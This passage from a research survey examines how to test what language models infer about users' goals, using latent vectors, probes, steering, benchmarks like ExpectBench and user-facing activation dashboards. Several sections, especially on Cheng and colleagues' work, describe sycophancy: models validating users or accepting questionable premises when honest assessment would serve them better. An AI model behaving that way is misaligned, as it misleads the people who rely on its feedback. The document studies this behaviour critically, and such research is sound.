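A vector that passes these tests may have no single number that stands for the wish for criticism, because *z* can be rotated without changing the predictions, as long as the network that uses it changes to match.

The simplest case is a system like the one in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), where *z* affects the choice through a weighted sum. Suppose the birdhouse's maker has *z* = (3, 1), and the weights for choosing a critique are (1, 0). The sum is 3, and only the first coordinate contributes. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns *z* into (1.41, 2.83) and the weights into (0.71, 0.71). The sum is still 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83 ≈ 3, but both coordinates now contribute.

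The penalty is the same for both versions. The prior and this system's encoder distribution each have the same shape in every direction, so rotating the space doesn't change the distance between them. Two training runs could therefore end with equally good predictions but different coordinates. When β is 0, the coordinates can differ in more ways, because a flexible network can also compensate for stretching or bending the space.

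Researchers can still find out what a coordinate does in one trained system by changing it for a single user, leaving the other coordinates alone, and seeing which replies the model now ranks higher. If a higher value moves critiques above praise whether the user shares a birdhouse, a short story or a spreadsheet, "wish for criticism" is a reasonable label. Researchers should keep to values that occur among real users, because extreme values can mislead just as strong steering can. They have to repeat the test after retraining.

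Describing a vector by the preferences it produces is safer, because those preferences stay the same under any rotation. For example, anyone can check the claim that with this *z*, the model ranks a critique above congratulations, and the user can confirm or reject it.

### Style and topic

A user's past choices and writing contain much besides her goals. Her review of a birdhouse kit, for instance, is mostly about the kit, so a vector that summarises her reviews will reflect what she bought unless someone removes the topic information.

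*LATTE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts from the vector of each of a user's past reviews a weighted average of the vectors of other people's earlier reviews of the same product. If the review's vector is (5, 3) and the average is (5, 1), the difference is (0, 2). A small network forecasts the next difference from the sequence so far. Another converts the forecast into a single artificial token, which an unmodified language model receives before it writes the user's next review.

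Forecasting is meant to deal with changing preferences. If preferences move by the same step with each review, the average of ten reviews is 5.5 steps behind the next one. The latest review is only one step behind, but its noise variance is ten times that of the average. A forecast that uses the order of the reviews can correct for the lag while still averaging out some of the noise.

On Amazon reviews, LATTE scored 0.259 on ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much wording two texts share in the same order. A fixed user vector scored 0.219, and the best competing method for compressing a user's history scored 0.245. Li and colleagues gave the competing single-token methods the same kind of converter, so the artificial token alone doesn't explain the gain. They also trained the forecast separately from the text generation. They warn that training them together can make the vector collapse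 while the language model relies on the product's description.

On a measure of shared wording, a vector scores higher if it captures a user's favourite phrases. That suits a program that writes in her voice, but her phrases may not show whether she wants her birdhouse criticised. The subtraction can also remove part of her goal, because it leaves only what distinguishes her from other reviewers. LATTE gives the most weight to reviewers whose earlier reviews resemble hers. If she and those reviewers all like blunt comments, that preference largely cancels out.

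To separate goals from style, researchers could swap vectors between two users who want the same thing but write differently. If both want criticism but only one writes formally, the swap may change the tone of the replies, but they should still contain criticism. Swapping vectors between users with the same style but different goals should change what the replies try to do and leave their tone the same.

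A vector can also mean different things for different requests. The reward model sees the request as well as *z*, so it could interpret the same *z* as wanting criticism when the request is about a birdhouse and praise when it is about a poem, without losing any accuracy. In *PECAN*, Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey (2024) address this problem for robots that adapt to a user's preferred style, such as defensive or aggressive driving. Their network compresses demonstrated movements into a task and a style, then reconstructs the movements from both. They point out that training without labels doesn't guarantee that the style part captures only style. In earlier systems, the same style value could produce different styles in different tasks.

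They therefore ask people to mark some demonstrations as similar in style. Braking late at a red light and tailgating might both count as aggressive. The network has to place demonstrations with the same label close together, even if the tasks differ. When the labels cover the extremes of a style, those extremes end up in the corners of the space, and a user can click on a point in between. In studies with a robot arm and a simulated car, participants preferred this space to the alternatives and described it as more consistent and intuitive, especially after some practice.

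For a chatbot, people could label a harsh review of a birdhouse and a heavy edit of a poem as serving the same wish. These labels would give the vectors a meaning that good prediction alone can't, but that meaning would reflect the labellers' idea of the wish, and the woman who built the birdhouse might group the replies differently.

### Testing what a dimension means

Researchers can also label a vector's dimensions after training. In *Probabilistic Digital Twins of Users*, David (2025) trained a network to compress answers from 2,058 people (about 1,144 short texts each) into vectors, then compared the answers of the people with the highest and lowest values on a dimension.

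Dimension 33 stood out because people with high values on it gave about 63 more extreme answers, such as "Strongly Agree", and about 73 fewer neutral ones than people with low values. A rank-based test gave a probability below 0.001 that differences this large would arise by chance. Cohen's *d*, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group, was above 0.8, which is conventionally considered a large effect. David concludes that the dimension captures strength of opinion and decisiveness.

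The statistics make it very unlikely that the pattern is noise, but it is less certain that its name is right. Some people may tick the ends of a scale out of habit, however strong their views are. The vectors also come from people's answers, so we should expect some difference in answers between the extremes. A stronger test would predict a different kind of behaviour, such as whether people who score high keep their opinions when someone argues against them.

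Comparing only the extremes also makes a weak relationship look strong. If a dimension accounts for just 6% of the variation in how often people give extreme answers, and both follow bell curves, comparing the top tenth with the bottom tenth would still give a *d* of about 0.9. Researchers should also report the relationship across everyone.

David warns against treating dimension 33 as special. Another training run could spread the same trait over several dimensions, because the space is determined only up to rotation and rescaling.

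### When the model explains its own vector

Researchers can also train the model to put its hidden input into words. Jiang and colleagues trained their recommendation system to produce a larger model's explanations after its three special tokens. As a check, they had it generate explanations from a user's profile and the tokens, without the user's history. Across 2,000 examples, these explanations had an average similarity of about 0.8 to the larger model's, where 1 means the text vectors point in the same direction.

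They caution that this doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful or that the tokens contain the reasons. The profile was visible, and training had changed the whole model. The tokens are identical for every user, so any detail about a particular person must have come from that person's profile. It would also help to know how similar the explanations for two different users are, because all explanations of shopping recommendations have a lot in common.

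Likewise, an explanation of a goal vector, such as "she wants criticism because she plans to sell it", may come from the birdhouse maker's message rather than from *z*. To check, researchers could keep the message fixed and insert the vector of a user who wants praise. If the explanation stays the same, it doesn't describe the vector.

### Goals stated in words

A system can avoid some of these problems by storing the goal as text. In *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that keeps a list of possible goals and revises it during a conversation. A shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12", and then add "don't buy dairy". After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest.

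In one version, the language model compares the sets in pairs and judges which is more likely given the conversation. A clear win or loss counts 2 points. If it judges both sets likely, each gets 1 point for a win, and if it judges both unlikely, each gets 1 for a loss. The estimated win rate of a set is

(wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

Suppose "wants criticism" clearly wins three comparisons and loses one. It has 6 points for wins and 2 for losses, so its estimated rate is 7/10. The assistant acts on a set of goals once the estimated rate is high enough and the uncertainty about that rate is low enough.

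The 0.7 estimates how often the language model would prefer "the user wants criticism" to the other goals on the list. It is not the probability that the user wants criticism, and every goal on the list could be wrong. More comparisons would reduce the calculated uncertainty even though the user had said nothing new.

The written list is still far easier to inspect than a vector. The user can read "don't buy dairy" and correct it, and rotation can't change what the words mean. But some preferences are hard to put into words, such as how gentle a critique should be, and a short list may leave them out. Words can also be vague. "Honest feedback", for example, covers both a kind suggestion and a harsh critique. Developers could train the system to write descriptions that help predict a user's next choice, but they would then have to check that the descriptions remained true, because false descriptions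 can also help prediction.

A readable goal may also have little influence on what the assistant does. In the system by Ma and colleagues, the part that chooses actions receives a list of likely goals and the whole conversation. Both human and language-model judges found that the assistant did better than a version given only the conversation, so tracking goals seems to help. But the users were simulated from written profiles, and better overall results don't show that a particular purchase followed from a particular goal.

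When the goals are a written list, researchers can easily test whether the assistant acts on them. They can change "don't buy dairy" to "buy dairy", leave the conversation as it was, and see whether butter appears in the basket. If it doesn't, the assistant may be following the conversation instead of the list. That could be better for the shopper, but it would mean that reading the list doesn't reveal what the assistant is acting on. Hiding the conversation would force the assistant to rely on the list, but the assistant would lose any information the list leaves out.

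## Comparing the model's assumptions with people's expectations

An assistant can follow its list of goals exactly even when the list is wrong. To check the list, researchers have to compare it with what the person wanted, and "wanted" can mean several things.

### What "wanted" can mean

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes AI that follows a person's instructions from AI that follows her intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. Technical researchers largely agree that a system shouldn't take instructions too literally. King Midas, for example, got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. Gabriel finds less agreement on whether an agent should do what a person intends or what is good for her, and what it should do if she lacks important information. Much of the literature doesn't separate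 these targets. The survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found that researchers used the terms "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably.

Five meanings matter when checking an inferred goal, and one example request can show how they differ. Suppose the birdhouse's maker writes, "Please correct the spelling in my advert." The advert gives no price and calls the birdhouse weatherproof, although she has mentioned using indoor glue.

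| What "wanted" means | Reply that fits | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Her literal instruction | Corrects the spelling and changes nothing else | Compare the reply with the words of the request |
| Her purpose, which is to sell the birdhouse | Also points out that the price is missing | Ask her what the advert is for, or assign her a purpose |
| What she expected beforehand | Corrects the spelling and adds a kind word | Ask her before she sees a reply |
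| What satisfied her afterwards | Rewrites the advert in livelier language | Ask her to rate the reply, or watch what she does next |
| What she endorses on reflection | Tells her to remove "weatherproof" | Explain the problem with the glue, give her time and ask again |

Each way of measuring what a user wanted is incomplete. If asked beforehand, she can name only what she has already thought of. Her rating afterwards depends on what she is able to judge, so her approval may not match whether the response met her goal. Her next action reveals a preference, but *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that such preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive, meaning adjusted to what seems available. For example, someone who has received only bland comments from chatbots may stop hoping for anything else.

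The last row is close to what *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between people and AI, calls informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she were rational and informed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) says that some methods try to infer these preferences from behaviour by correcting for known biases. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to these methods, because somebody has to decide which of the person's choices were biased.

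A model's inferred goal can match one of these meanings and miss the other four. A study that reports a match therefore has to state which meaning it measured.

### Asking the model what it assumes

The simplest way to find out what a model assumes about a user is to ask it. Myra Cheng and colleagues do this in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* to explain social sycophancy, in which a model affirms what users did or felt when an honest assessment would have served them better.

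In the open-ended version, the prompt asks the model for its three most likely descriptions of the user, with a probability for each, before it replies. For a user who felt left out because a friend hadn't invited them to her wedding, Llama-70B gave 50% to a hurt user seeking validation, 30% to a confused one seeking an explanation and 20% to an angry one seeking empathy. Across three collections of messages about personal problems, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' answers. For a sample of general chatbot conversations, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

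The structured version has nine dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1. Five are kinds of support that psychologists distinguish, such as emotional support and information. The other four are whether the user seeks validation, seeks objectivity, is in the right, and knows more about the situation than the model does.

Cheng and colleagues had three people score 90 messages on the same dimensions, then measured how well the models agreed with them using AUC, the chance that a model scores a message that people rated high above one they rated low. Guessing gives 0.5. The three largest models, Llama-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini, averaged about 0.72. They did best on emotional support, with 0.90 to 0.92, and much worse on objectivity, with 0.60 to 0.69.

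AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model added 0.2 to every score for validation, its AUC would stay the same, although it would now overestimate how much everybody wants validation. Cheng and colleagues suspect this kind of overestimate, and the AUC is no evidence against it. The annotators also hadn't written the messages, so agreement with them shows only that a model interprets a message much as another reader would. Both could be wrong about what the writer wanted.

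Asking a model about its assumptions can also change them, as some of Choi and colleagues' follow-up questions did. When Cheng and colleagues asked for structured assumptions before replies, the replies were sometimes more sycophantic than usual.

### From stated assumptions to activations

To connect the stated assumptions to the model's internal state, Cheng and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens in a message and trained linear probes to predict the scores from the averages. For Llama-70B, the probes accounted for 64% of the variation in scores on average and about 91% in emotional support.

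Several models produced the scores, so some probes predict Gemini's scores for a user from Llama's activations, and Llama's own assumptions about that user may differ. Probes for Llama-70B did best with Llama-70B's own scores, perhaps because these match its internal state better. Hurt feelings are also easy to recognise from the words alone, so Garg's advice to compare a probe with a word counter applies here. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may capture features of the language that merely accompany an assumption.

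They then steered Llama along the probe directions and had a language model rate the replies from 1 to 5 for three kinds of sycophancy: validating the user's feelings, hedging instead of giving clear advice, and accepting a questionable premise. They expected six of the assumptions to increase sycophancy and three to reduce it. As a group, the six increased validation and hedging. Steering towards the assumption that the user wants information reduced validation and acceptance of questionable premises.

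Cheng and colleagues expected less sycophancy when the model assumed that the user was seeking objectivity, but the replies hedged more. They suggest that steering a model away from objectivity makes it more opinionated and so more direct. The dimension's label matched what the probe predicted, but it poorly described the effect of steering. They left this dimension out of its group when they analysed the steering results, so that group's results look more consistent than they would have under the original hypothesis.

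Most of the reported effects are rank correlations between the dose and the rating. A correlation of 1 means that every increase in dose raised the rating, however slightly, so the effect could still be small. Cheng and colleagues describe the change in accepting premises as small. The effects were weak and noisy on factual questions and questions with false beliefs about cancer.

Steering along assumptions lowered the quality of replies, as scored by a separate model, by at most about 10%, while steering along directions trained on sycophancy itself lowered it by more than half. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that assumptions are an intermediate step on the way to sycophancy. The result is a practical reason to prefer their method, but a direction can change replies without much loss of quality even if sycophancy doesn't normally arise through it.

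### What people expect from an AI

To find out whether models' assumptions about users are right, Cheng and colleagues asked crowdworkers what people want from a reply. One group imagined asking an AI system a question and chose the kind of support they would mainly expect. The other group read a question and chose the kind of support they thought the asker was mainly seeking. Both groups could choose information, esteem support (such as validation or reassurance) or emotional support.

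Fifty of the questions were posts from AITA, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The rest came from 48 pairs that GPT-4o wrote and the researchers checked. In each pair, one version implicitly asks for validation ("This headache is probably nothing, right?") and the other asks for information about the same situation.

| Questions | Listener | Information | Esteem or emotional support |
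|---|---|---|---|
| Implicitly seeking validation | Person | 6% | 94% |
| Implicitly seeking validation | AI | 42% | 58% |
| Seeking information | Person | 80% | 20% |
| Seeking information | AI | 77% | 23% |
| AITA posts | Person | 68% chose support, so 32% | 68% |
| AITA posts | AI | 46% | 54% |

Cheng and colleagues call the difference an expectation gap. On both the AITA posts and the questions that implicitly seek validation, the models' average score for seeking validation was above 0.72. The researchers conclude that models learned what people want from one another and don't adjust when the user is talking to a machine.

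The size of the gap is uncertain for the AITA posts. Three workers judged each post in each group, giving 150 judgements per group. Even if these were independent, the true difference could plausibly be from 3 to 25 points.

More than half of the judgements for an AI still favoured support, with 36% for esteem support and 21% for emotional support. If the two are counted together, support is the best guess for both listeners when someone asks a question that is quietly meant to get validation, and a well-calibrated model should only be less sure of it when the listener is an AI. If they are counted separately, the best guess for an AI becomes information, at 42%.

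The models' scores can't be compared directly with these percentages, because the workers had to pick one kind of support, while the models scored each kind separately and often gave high scores to several. On the AITA posts, for example, the models averaged 0.73 for seeking validation and 0.76 for seeking information. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also counted how often a model's average score for the six sycophantic assumptions exceeded its average for the other three. By this measure too, the models assumed a wish for support more often than people did for an AI.

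That result depends on which dimensions go into the averages. One of the three is tangible support, such as money or help with chores, which the models rightly scored near zero. On the AITA posts, the overall averages are 0.53 for the six and 0.48 for the three. Leaving out tangible support raises the second average to 0.70, above the first. It also reverses the order for the questions that implicitly seek validation. The models clearly infer a wish for validation from these messages, but the evidence that they infer too much of it is weaker than it appears from the percentages.

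### Expecting, seeking and wanting

The two groups of workers also answered different questions, one about what they themselves would expect and the other about what somebody else was seeking. "Expect" can mean "predict", so a person may expect information from an AI because she thinks a machine can't offer real sympathy, and still wish it could. Part of the gap could therefore come from the difference in wording, even if people want the same from both listeners.

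None of the workers had the problem they were judging; they only imagined asking about it. People who choose to take a painful question to a chatbot may want comfort more than the average worker who imagines doing so, or they may have chosen a chatbot because they want a blunt answer. The AITA posts have a further problem, because the posters wrote them for human readers.

Cheng and colleagues ran a second experiment to remove the difference in wording. Annotators read a text described either as a message or as a user's message to an AI, and inferred what its writer wanted. Across 90 messages, they thought the writer wanted more information and practical help when the text was described as a message to an AI. This supports part of the expectation gap, but Cheng and colleagues do not describe a significantly weaker wish for validation, and the annotators were still judging other people's messages.

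The researchers also caution that the expectations people report may differ from what they actually want. A better test would recruit people who have a question of their own, randomly tell each one that either a person or an AI will reply, and ask them all, "What do you most want from the reply?"

### What follow-up messages reveal

Users leave evidence of what they wanted when they write back. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 4.8 million conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, to build a benchmark called ExpectBench. A language model reads the first request and the user's later messages, then writes what the user had hoped to get from the first reply. It has to ignore new tasks and anything that only repeats the request. The final benchmark contains 12,000 conversations and 34,876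 expectations, about 2.9 per conversation.

In one conversation, a man asked for a cover letter based on his résumé. He then wanted it shorter and less grandiose, with more personality. He found the next draft too excited. Later he asked the model to mention that he had just returned to America from China. The extracted expectations include a concise letter, a personable tone with subtle humour and a mention of his return.

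To score a new model, Li and colleagues give it only the first request. GPT-4o then rates from 1 to 5 how well the reply meets each expectation. On 283 expectations, its ratings correlated at 0.96 with those of four human annotators. GPT-4o's own replies scored highest, averaging 2.72, and five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 2.00 and 2.69. These are small or older models, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

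The low averages also don't mean that most replies disappoint people. The benchmark lists only what users asked for after the first reply, which is usually something that reply had failed to provide. If ChatGPT got the length right but the tone wrong, the list includes only the tone, so a new model with the right tone would receive full marks even if its length were badly wrong.

Li and colleagues also test whether models can predict the expectations from the first request. The model lists *k* predictions, and its coverage is the share of the user's actual expectations that at least one prediction matches, averaged over *N* requests:

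Covₖ = (1/N) Σ |E(q) ∩ Êₖ(q)| / |E(q)|

Here *E*(*q*) is the set of expectations extracted for request *q*, and *Ê*ₖ(*q*) is the set of *k* predictions. Suppose the birdhouse's maker later reveals that she wanted a shorter advert, a price and a joke. If the model's ten predictions match only the price, coverage for her request is one third. A separate language model checks whether a prediction and an expectation match in meaning. With ten predictions, the best model covered about 40% of expectations.

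Coverage doesn't penalize wrong predictions, so a model can raise its score by listing things that most people want, such as clarity and useful detail. Comparing each model with a fixed list of ten common expectations would show how much it had inferred about the particular request. There is also no estimate of the highest coverage possible from the request alone. No one could tell from a résumé that its owner will want a joke, and another person with the same résumé might not. If careful human readers also covered 40% of the expectations, the models would be missing nothing that the request contained.

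Li and colleagues conclude that replies fall short mainly because models fail to infer what users want, and less because they write imperfect replies. They point out that models tend to do badly at predicting the same kinds of expectation that they fail to satisfy, such as practical usefulness. That pattern would also appear if those expectations were harder both to predict and to satisfy. A more direct test would give the model the list of expectations along with the request. If its score then rose to nearly 5, the problem would be inference.

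They also built LENS, a system that supplies an inferred expectation as an explicit input. A small model reads the request, and a trained converter turns its output into four vectors for the main model. The average score rose from 2.17 to 2.37 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.39 to 2.50 for Mistral-7B. The vectors depend only on the request, so two people who type the same words get the same vectors. Inserting the vectors from an unrelated request would show whether scores improve because of the inferred expectations or because the vectors make replies fuller in general.

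### The users who never write back

ExpectBench can't include people who left after reading the first reply, either because they had what they wanted or because they gave up. Its filters also limit the sample to conversations of 3 to 15 turns in which the reply the user found unsatisfactory is at least 450 tokens long, and they exclude requests about coding and mathematics.

This can bias the benchmark badly. Suppose 100 people show a chatbot a birdhouse, all using the same words. Seventy want praise, 30 want criticism, and the chatbot praises everyone. Ten of the 30 write back to ask for criticism, and the other 20 give up. A benchmark built from follow-up messages would contain only those ten conversations, all with people who wanted criticism. A model trained to predict that users want criticism would score perfectly but disappoint the 70 people who wanted praise.

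To correct for this, researchers could ask a random sample of users what they had wanted, whether or not they wrote back. If 30% had wanted criticism, researchers could tell that the benchmark's figure was 100% because of who replied.

### Goals that form during the conversation

The man with the cover letter asked for more personality, then found the result too excited. Li and colleagues describe such expectations as present from the start, but he may have worked out what he wanted by reading drafts he disliked.

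In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train models for this situation. In their example, a user requests a personal essay about a hard lesson and feels the first draft is wrong, but doesn't know why. She asks for "a unique tone" but can't say which. She finds an emotional draft too much and a cooler one too distant, and only then realises that she wants an essay that is restrained but still revealing.

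They represent the user's goals after turn *t* as a set *I*ₜ, and the more specific goals that she could adopt next as *R*(*I*ₜ). A reply adds a specific goal to the set if it asks about that goal directly or offers an example that satisfies it:

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ { goals in R(Iₜ) that the reply brings up }

A user who wants a poem about an animal may see one about a dog and realise that she wants a poem about a pet, and then that the pet should be a cat. Kim and colleagues built simulated users that discover their goals this way and rewarded models for each goal they helped uncover. The models learned to alternate between offering several options and developing one of them.

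A user like this may have no prior expectation for the model to match. If researchers had asked the essay writer beforehand which tone she wanted, she would have had to say "I don't know." A model that inferred a definite tone at that point would be wrong, even if she later chose that tone. A probe whose only outputs are "restrained" and "emotional" couldn't show that the model had correctly recognised her uncertainty. The inferred goal should be only as specific as hers, and should become more specific as she decides what she wants.

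Kim and colleagues tested their trained model with 75 people who wrote a story, poem or essay. In the group that used it, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for an untrained model instructed to help users discover their goals. If the three groups were the same size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Some participants said the trained model seemed to anticipate what they were thinking. These results measure satisfaction afterwards, and a persuasive model could receive the same comments.

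The simulated users never abandon a goal once they discover it. To check this assumption, Kim and colleagues examined all 75 conversations and found a genuine reversal of preference in only four. People seem to refine their goals much more often than they reverse them, at least during a writing task of about 15 minutes.

It is harder to tell whether a user discovers a goal or acquires it from the model. Kim and colleagues assume that people already lean towards the goals they end up with, but acknowledge that some users may have no initial direction, which would give the model more influence over what they come to want. Finding few reversals doesn't rule out this influence, because someone who accepts the model's first suggestion and keeps it never reverses anything.

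An experiment could test whether people already had a tone in mind or got it from the model's drafts by randomly varying which draft they see first. If people who first see a restrained essay and people who first see an emotional one end up wanting much the same mix of tones, they probably already had preferences. If each group ends up preferring whatever it saw first, the model's suggestions shaped the goal, and a match between the model's inference and the user's final goal would be poor evidence that the model had understood the user.

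### The comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to have recorded people's own goals before a conversation and compared them with readings from the model's activations, though several come close. Chen and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both compared readings with what users said about themselves, but neither group asked what people wanted from a reply. Kwon probed for goals, but only those of invented writers.

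Other researchers have recorded real users' goals without looking inside the model. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026), participants had to state an intention when they opened a conversation. They couldn't change it later and were supposed to start a new conversation if their intention changed. This labels each conversation clearly but excludes goals that form along the way. *OnGoal* (2025) asked 20 people who were writing an article with a chatbot to review their goals after each message, which suits changing goals better.

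The missing study could combine these designs. Participants would bring their own requests to an open model, whose activations researchers can record. Before seeing each reply, participants would rate how much they want praise, criticism and information, with "I don't know yet" as an option. Researchers would estimate the model's inferred goal from its activations at the end of the participant's message, using a probe or decoder trained on data from other people. A few outside readers would guess the participant's goal from the conversation alone, which would give a rough estimate of what the text reveals.

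When a participant says that she wants criticism, the possible results would mean different things:

| Outside readers guess | Reading says | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | Criticism | The text reveals the goal, and the model probably inferred it |
| Criticism | Praise | The model missed the goal, or the tool misread the model |
| Praise | Praise | The text was misleading |
| Praise | Criticism | The model noticed something the readers missed, or the match is luck |

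The second row needs a further test. Researchers could change the activation from praise to criticism and see whether the reply changes accordingly. If the reply already offered criticism before the change, the tool probably misread the model.

Participants should also rate the reply after reading it and again some weeks later, when they know whether the birdhouse sold. This would show how often the same person's expectation, satisfaction and considered judgement differ.

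Asking people about their goals before they write a message may make them write more clearly than usual. To measure this, researchers could have a random half of the participants state their goals after sending the message but before seeing the reply. If outside readers guess the goals of both halves equally well, asking first probably hasn't made the messages much clearer.

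## Letting users and developers check during use

Researchers have to ask people what they wanted from a reply. During ordinary use, a chatbot could show users the goals it has inferred and let them correct any mistakes. How much this verifies depends on how the displayed goals are derived from the model and whether users notice when they are wrong.

### A dashboard for the user

Chen and colleagues built a display of this kind, called TalkTuner, using their Llama-2 probes. A panel beside the chat showed the user's most probable age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence from 0 to 100%. Every attribute began as "unknown". Users could pin a value at 100% or 0%. The program then steered the chatbot's activations to match, and the chatbot rewrote its answer.

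The 19 participants asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They did one task with an ordinary chat window, one with the display, and one with the display and its controls. Most were students or researchers, so they may have been better than average at interpreting the display.

The display reached 78% accuracy after six turns. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. One woman mentioned that she didn't own any dresses, and the display then listed her as a man with little schooling. The difference between men and women is uncertain because only six of the 11 women had conversations longer than four turns.

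Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the display was right about them. That is a questionable basis for trust, since a chatbot can guess a user's age correctly and still give them a bad travel plan. The controls gave some people reasons to distrust the chatbot. One woman got better answers after she set her gender to male. A man who wanted a ten-day trip to the Maldives received an eight-day itinerary after he set his socioeconomic status to low.

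### What a correction proves

If a user changes a displayed value and the reply changes accordingly, the control affects the chatbot's behaviour. But in TalkTuner, the displayed values come from the reading probes, while the controls steer the chatbot with separate control probes, so a correction doesn't directly test the displayed value.

Chen and colleagues tested both sets of probes by using them to steer the model. For each of 30 questions per attribute, they generated two replies for contrasting users, such as a man and a woman, and asked GPT-4 to match each reply to its user. GPT-4 was right 93% to 100% of the time with the control probes and 80% to 93% with the reading probes, compared with 50% for guessing. So the directions behind the display also affect replies, but less reliably than those behind the controls.

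A user's correction is weaker evidence about what the model had inferred beforehand. Suppose a similar panel for goals shows "criticism" to the birdhouse's maker. She changes it to "praise", and the model congratulates her instead of listing flaws. The model may have misjudged her at first, but strong steering towards praise could produce congratulations whatever it had inferred. Some of Kwon's models had correctly encoded that writers wanted recognition, and steering still changed the models' replies.

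The chatbot's reply before a user corrects the panel is a better clue to what the model inferred than its reply afterwards. One man in the dashboard study noticed that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses while the panel listed him as female. The panel was wrong about him but matched the chatbot's behaviour, which Chen and colleagues saw several times. Users could also pin the value the panel already shows. If the reply then changes a lot, the control is adding something the model hadn't inferred as strongly.

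Successful corrections also can't show that the panel includes every assumption that matters. The model might assume the birdhouse's maker is a child and use very simple words whether it praises or criticises her work. If the panel showed only "praise" and "criticism", she couldn't use it to find or correct that assumption.

A panel could leave out many of a model's inferences about a user. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) examined 143,616 claims that 12 models made when writing about users from a few facts. Users had never communicated nearly half of what the models appeared to know about them. In a pilot with repeated rounds, nine of the models steadily added about 5 to 15 inferred attributes per round. Six rounds at that rate would add 30 to 90 attributes, while TalkTuner shows four. The models may have made some of these claims only because they had to write about the user, so fewer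 may affect an ordinary reply.

### Whether a display improves people's judgement

The largest of these user studies concerns the chatbot's own traits rather than the user's goals. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, displayed six traits of Llama-3.1-8B, including empathy and sycophancy. For each trait they computed a difference-of-means direction *v*, then scored the activation *a* at the end of the user's message:

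s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

With *v* = (2, 0) and *a* = (1, 3), the score is 2/4, so the activation extends half as far in *v*'s direction as *v* does. The researchers rescaled the scores so that users could compare traits.

The 246 participants each had two ten-minute chats, the first without a display. For the second, 81 people again had no display, 85 saw a chart computed once from the chatbot's instructions, and 80 saw a chart that changed after every message. Participants rated the chatbot's traits before and after chatting, and the researchers measured how far these ratings were from the scores.

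Participants with either display came closer to the average scores for the conversation. The effect size was 0.36, so if errors follow a bell curve, the average participant with a display did better than about 64% of those without one. Participants with the changing chart did better than those with the fixed one by a similar margin, 0.32. Only participants without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot.

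The study used the same scores for the display and for the answer key. Karny and colleagues point out that participants couldn't simply copy a number, because they had to judge the whole conversation. Their results show that people can learn from the display, but not that the display describes the chatbot correctly. In the first chats, when nobody had a display, people's ratings of the ordinary assistant were further from the scores after ten minutes of chatting than before. People may have misread the chatbot, or the scores may not describe the behaviour that people see.

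One participant ignored the changing chart and called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic". The replies did read as supportive, but the chatbot's empathy score had been negative at every turn, so the researchers counted the participant's judgment as a large error. They had validated the scores with instructions that asked for different amounts of each trait, and the scores followed those amounts closely, but they changed much less in response to some messages within a conversation. Messages written to provoke empathy raised the ordinary assistant's empathy score by 0.66, while messages written to provoke sycophancy raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. A display of inferred goals would need to be sensitive to changes within a conversation, because people often reveal what they want as they talk.

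An earlier experiment gives some reason to worry about trust. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support. Those who saw a display of the chatbot's predicted traits reported more trust at the end than those who did not (5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13), but they felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour and revised the chatbot's instructions no more often. The trust result is fragile, because the change in trust during the experiment did not differ reliably between the groups.

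### Starting from a puzzling reply

A user might not look at a panel until a reply surprises her. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes an application called Latent Mirror for this situation. The design is speculative and untested.

In one example, a user asks why her assistant keeps recommending low-sodium recipes and short walks. Latent Mirror would search her past conversations and look for internal features associated with these recommendations. It might suggest that the assistant has inferred a chronic illness, and show her the passage where she once mentioned a symptom. She could then suppress the feature and see whether the recommendations change.

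This design would not limit her to a fixed list of attributes, and the passage would help her judge whether the inference was reasonable. But recognising the passage could make the explanation too convincing. She can confirm that she mentioned the symptom, but she can't know from memory whether it led to the recipes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that steering can have side effects and that tools for describing activations may produce false explanations.

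A simpler check, which doesn't require access to activations, is to delete the passage from her history and ask for recipes again. If the new recipes are still low in sodium, the symptom is probably not the whole explanation.

### Uncorrected errors and unwanted truths

Users may leave a displayed goal unchanged even when it is wrong. Suppose a panel shows the wrong goal to 20 of 100 users, and 10 of those 20 correct it. A developer who counts every uncorrected goal as right would estimate the panel's accuracy at 90%, when it is really 80%. Most people would notice a wrong age, but someone who hasn't decided what she wants may accept "criticism" as her goal because it sounds reasonable.

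Researchers could measure how often people correct wrong goals by showing a few randomly chosen participants a deliberately wrong goal and telling them afterwards. If people correct half of these planted errors, ten corrections of real errors would suggest that there were about 20 real errors. The estimate works only if the planted errors are as easy to notice as the real ones.

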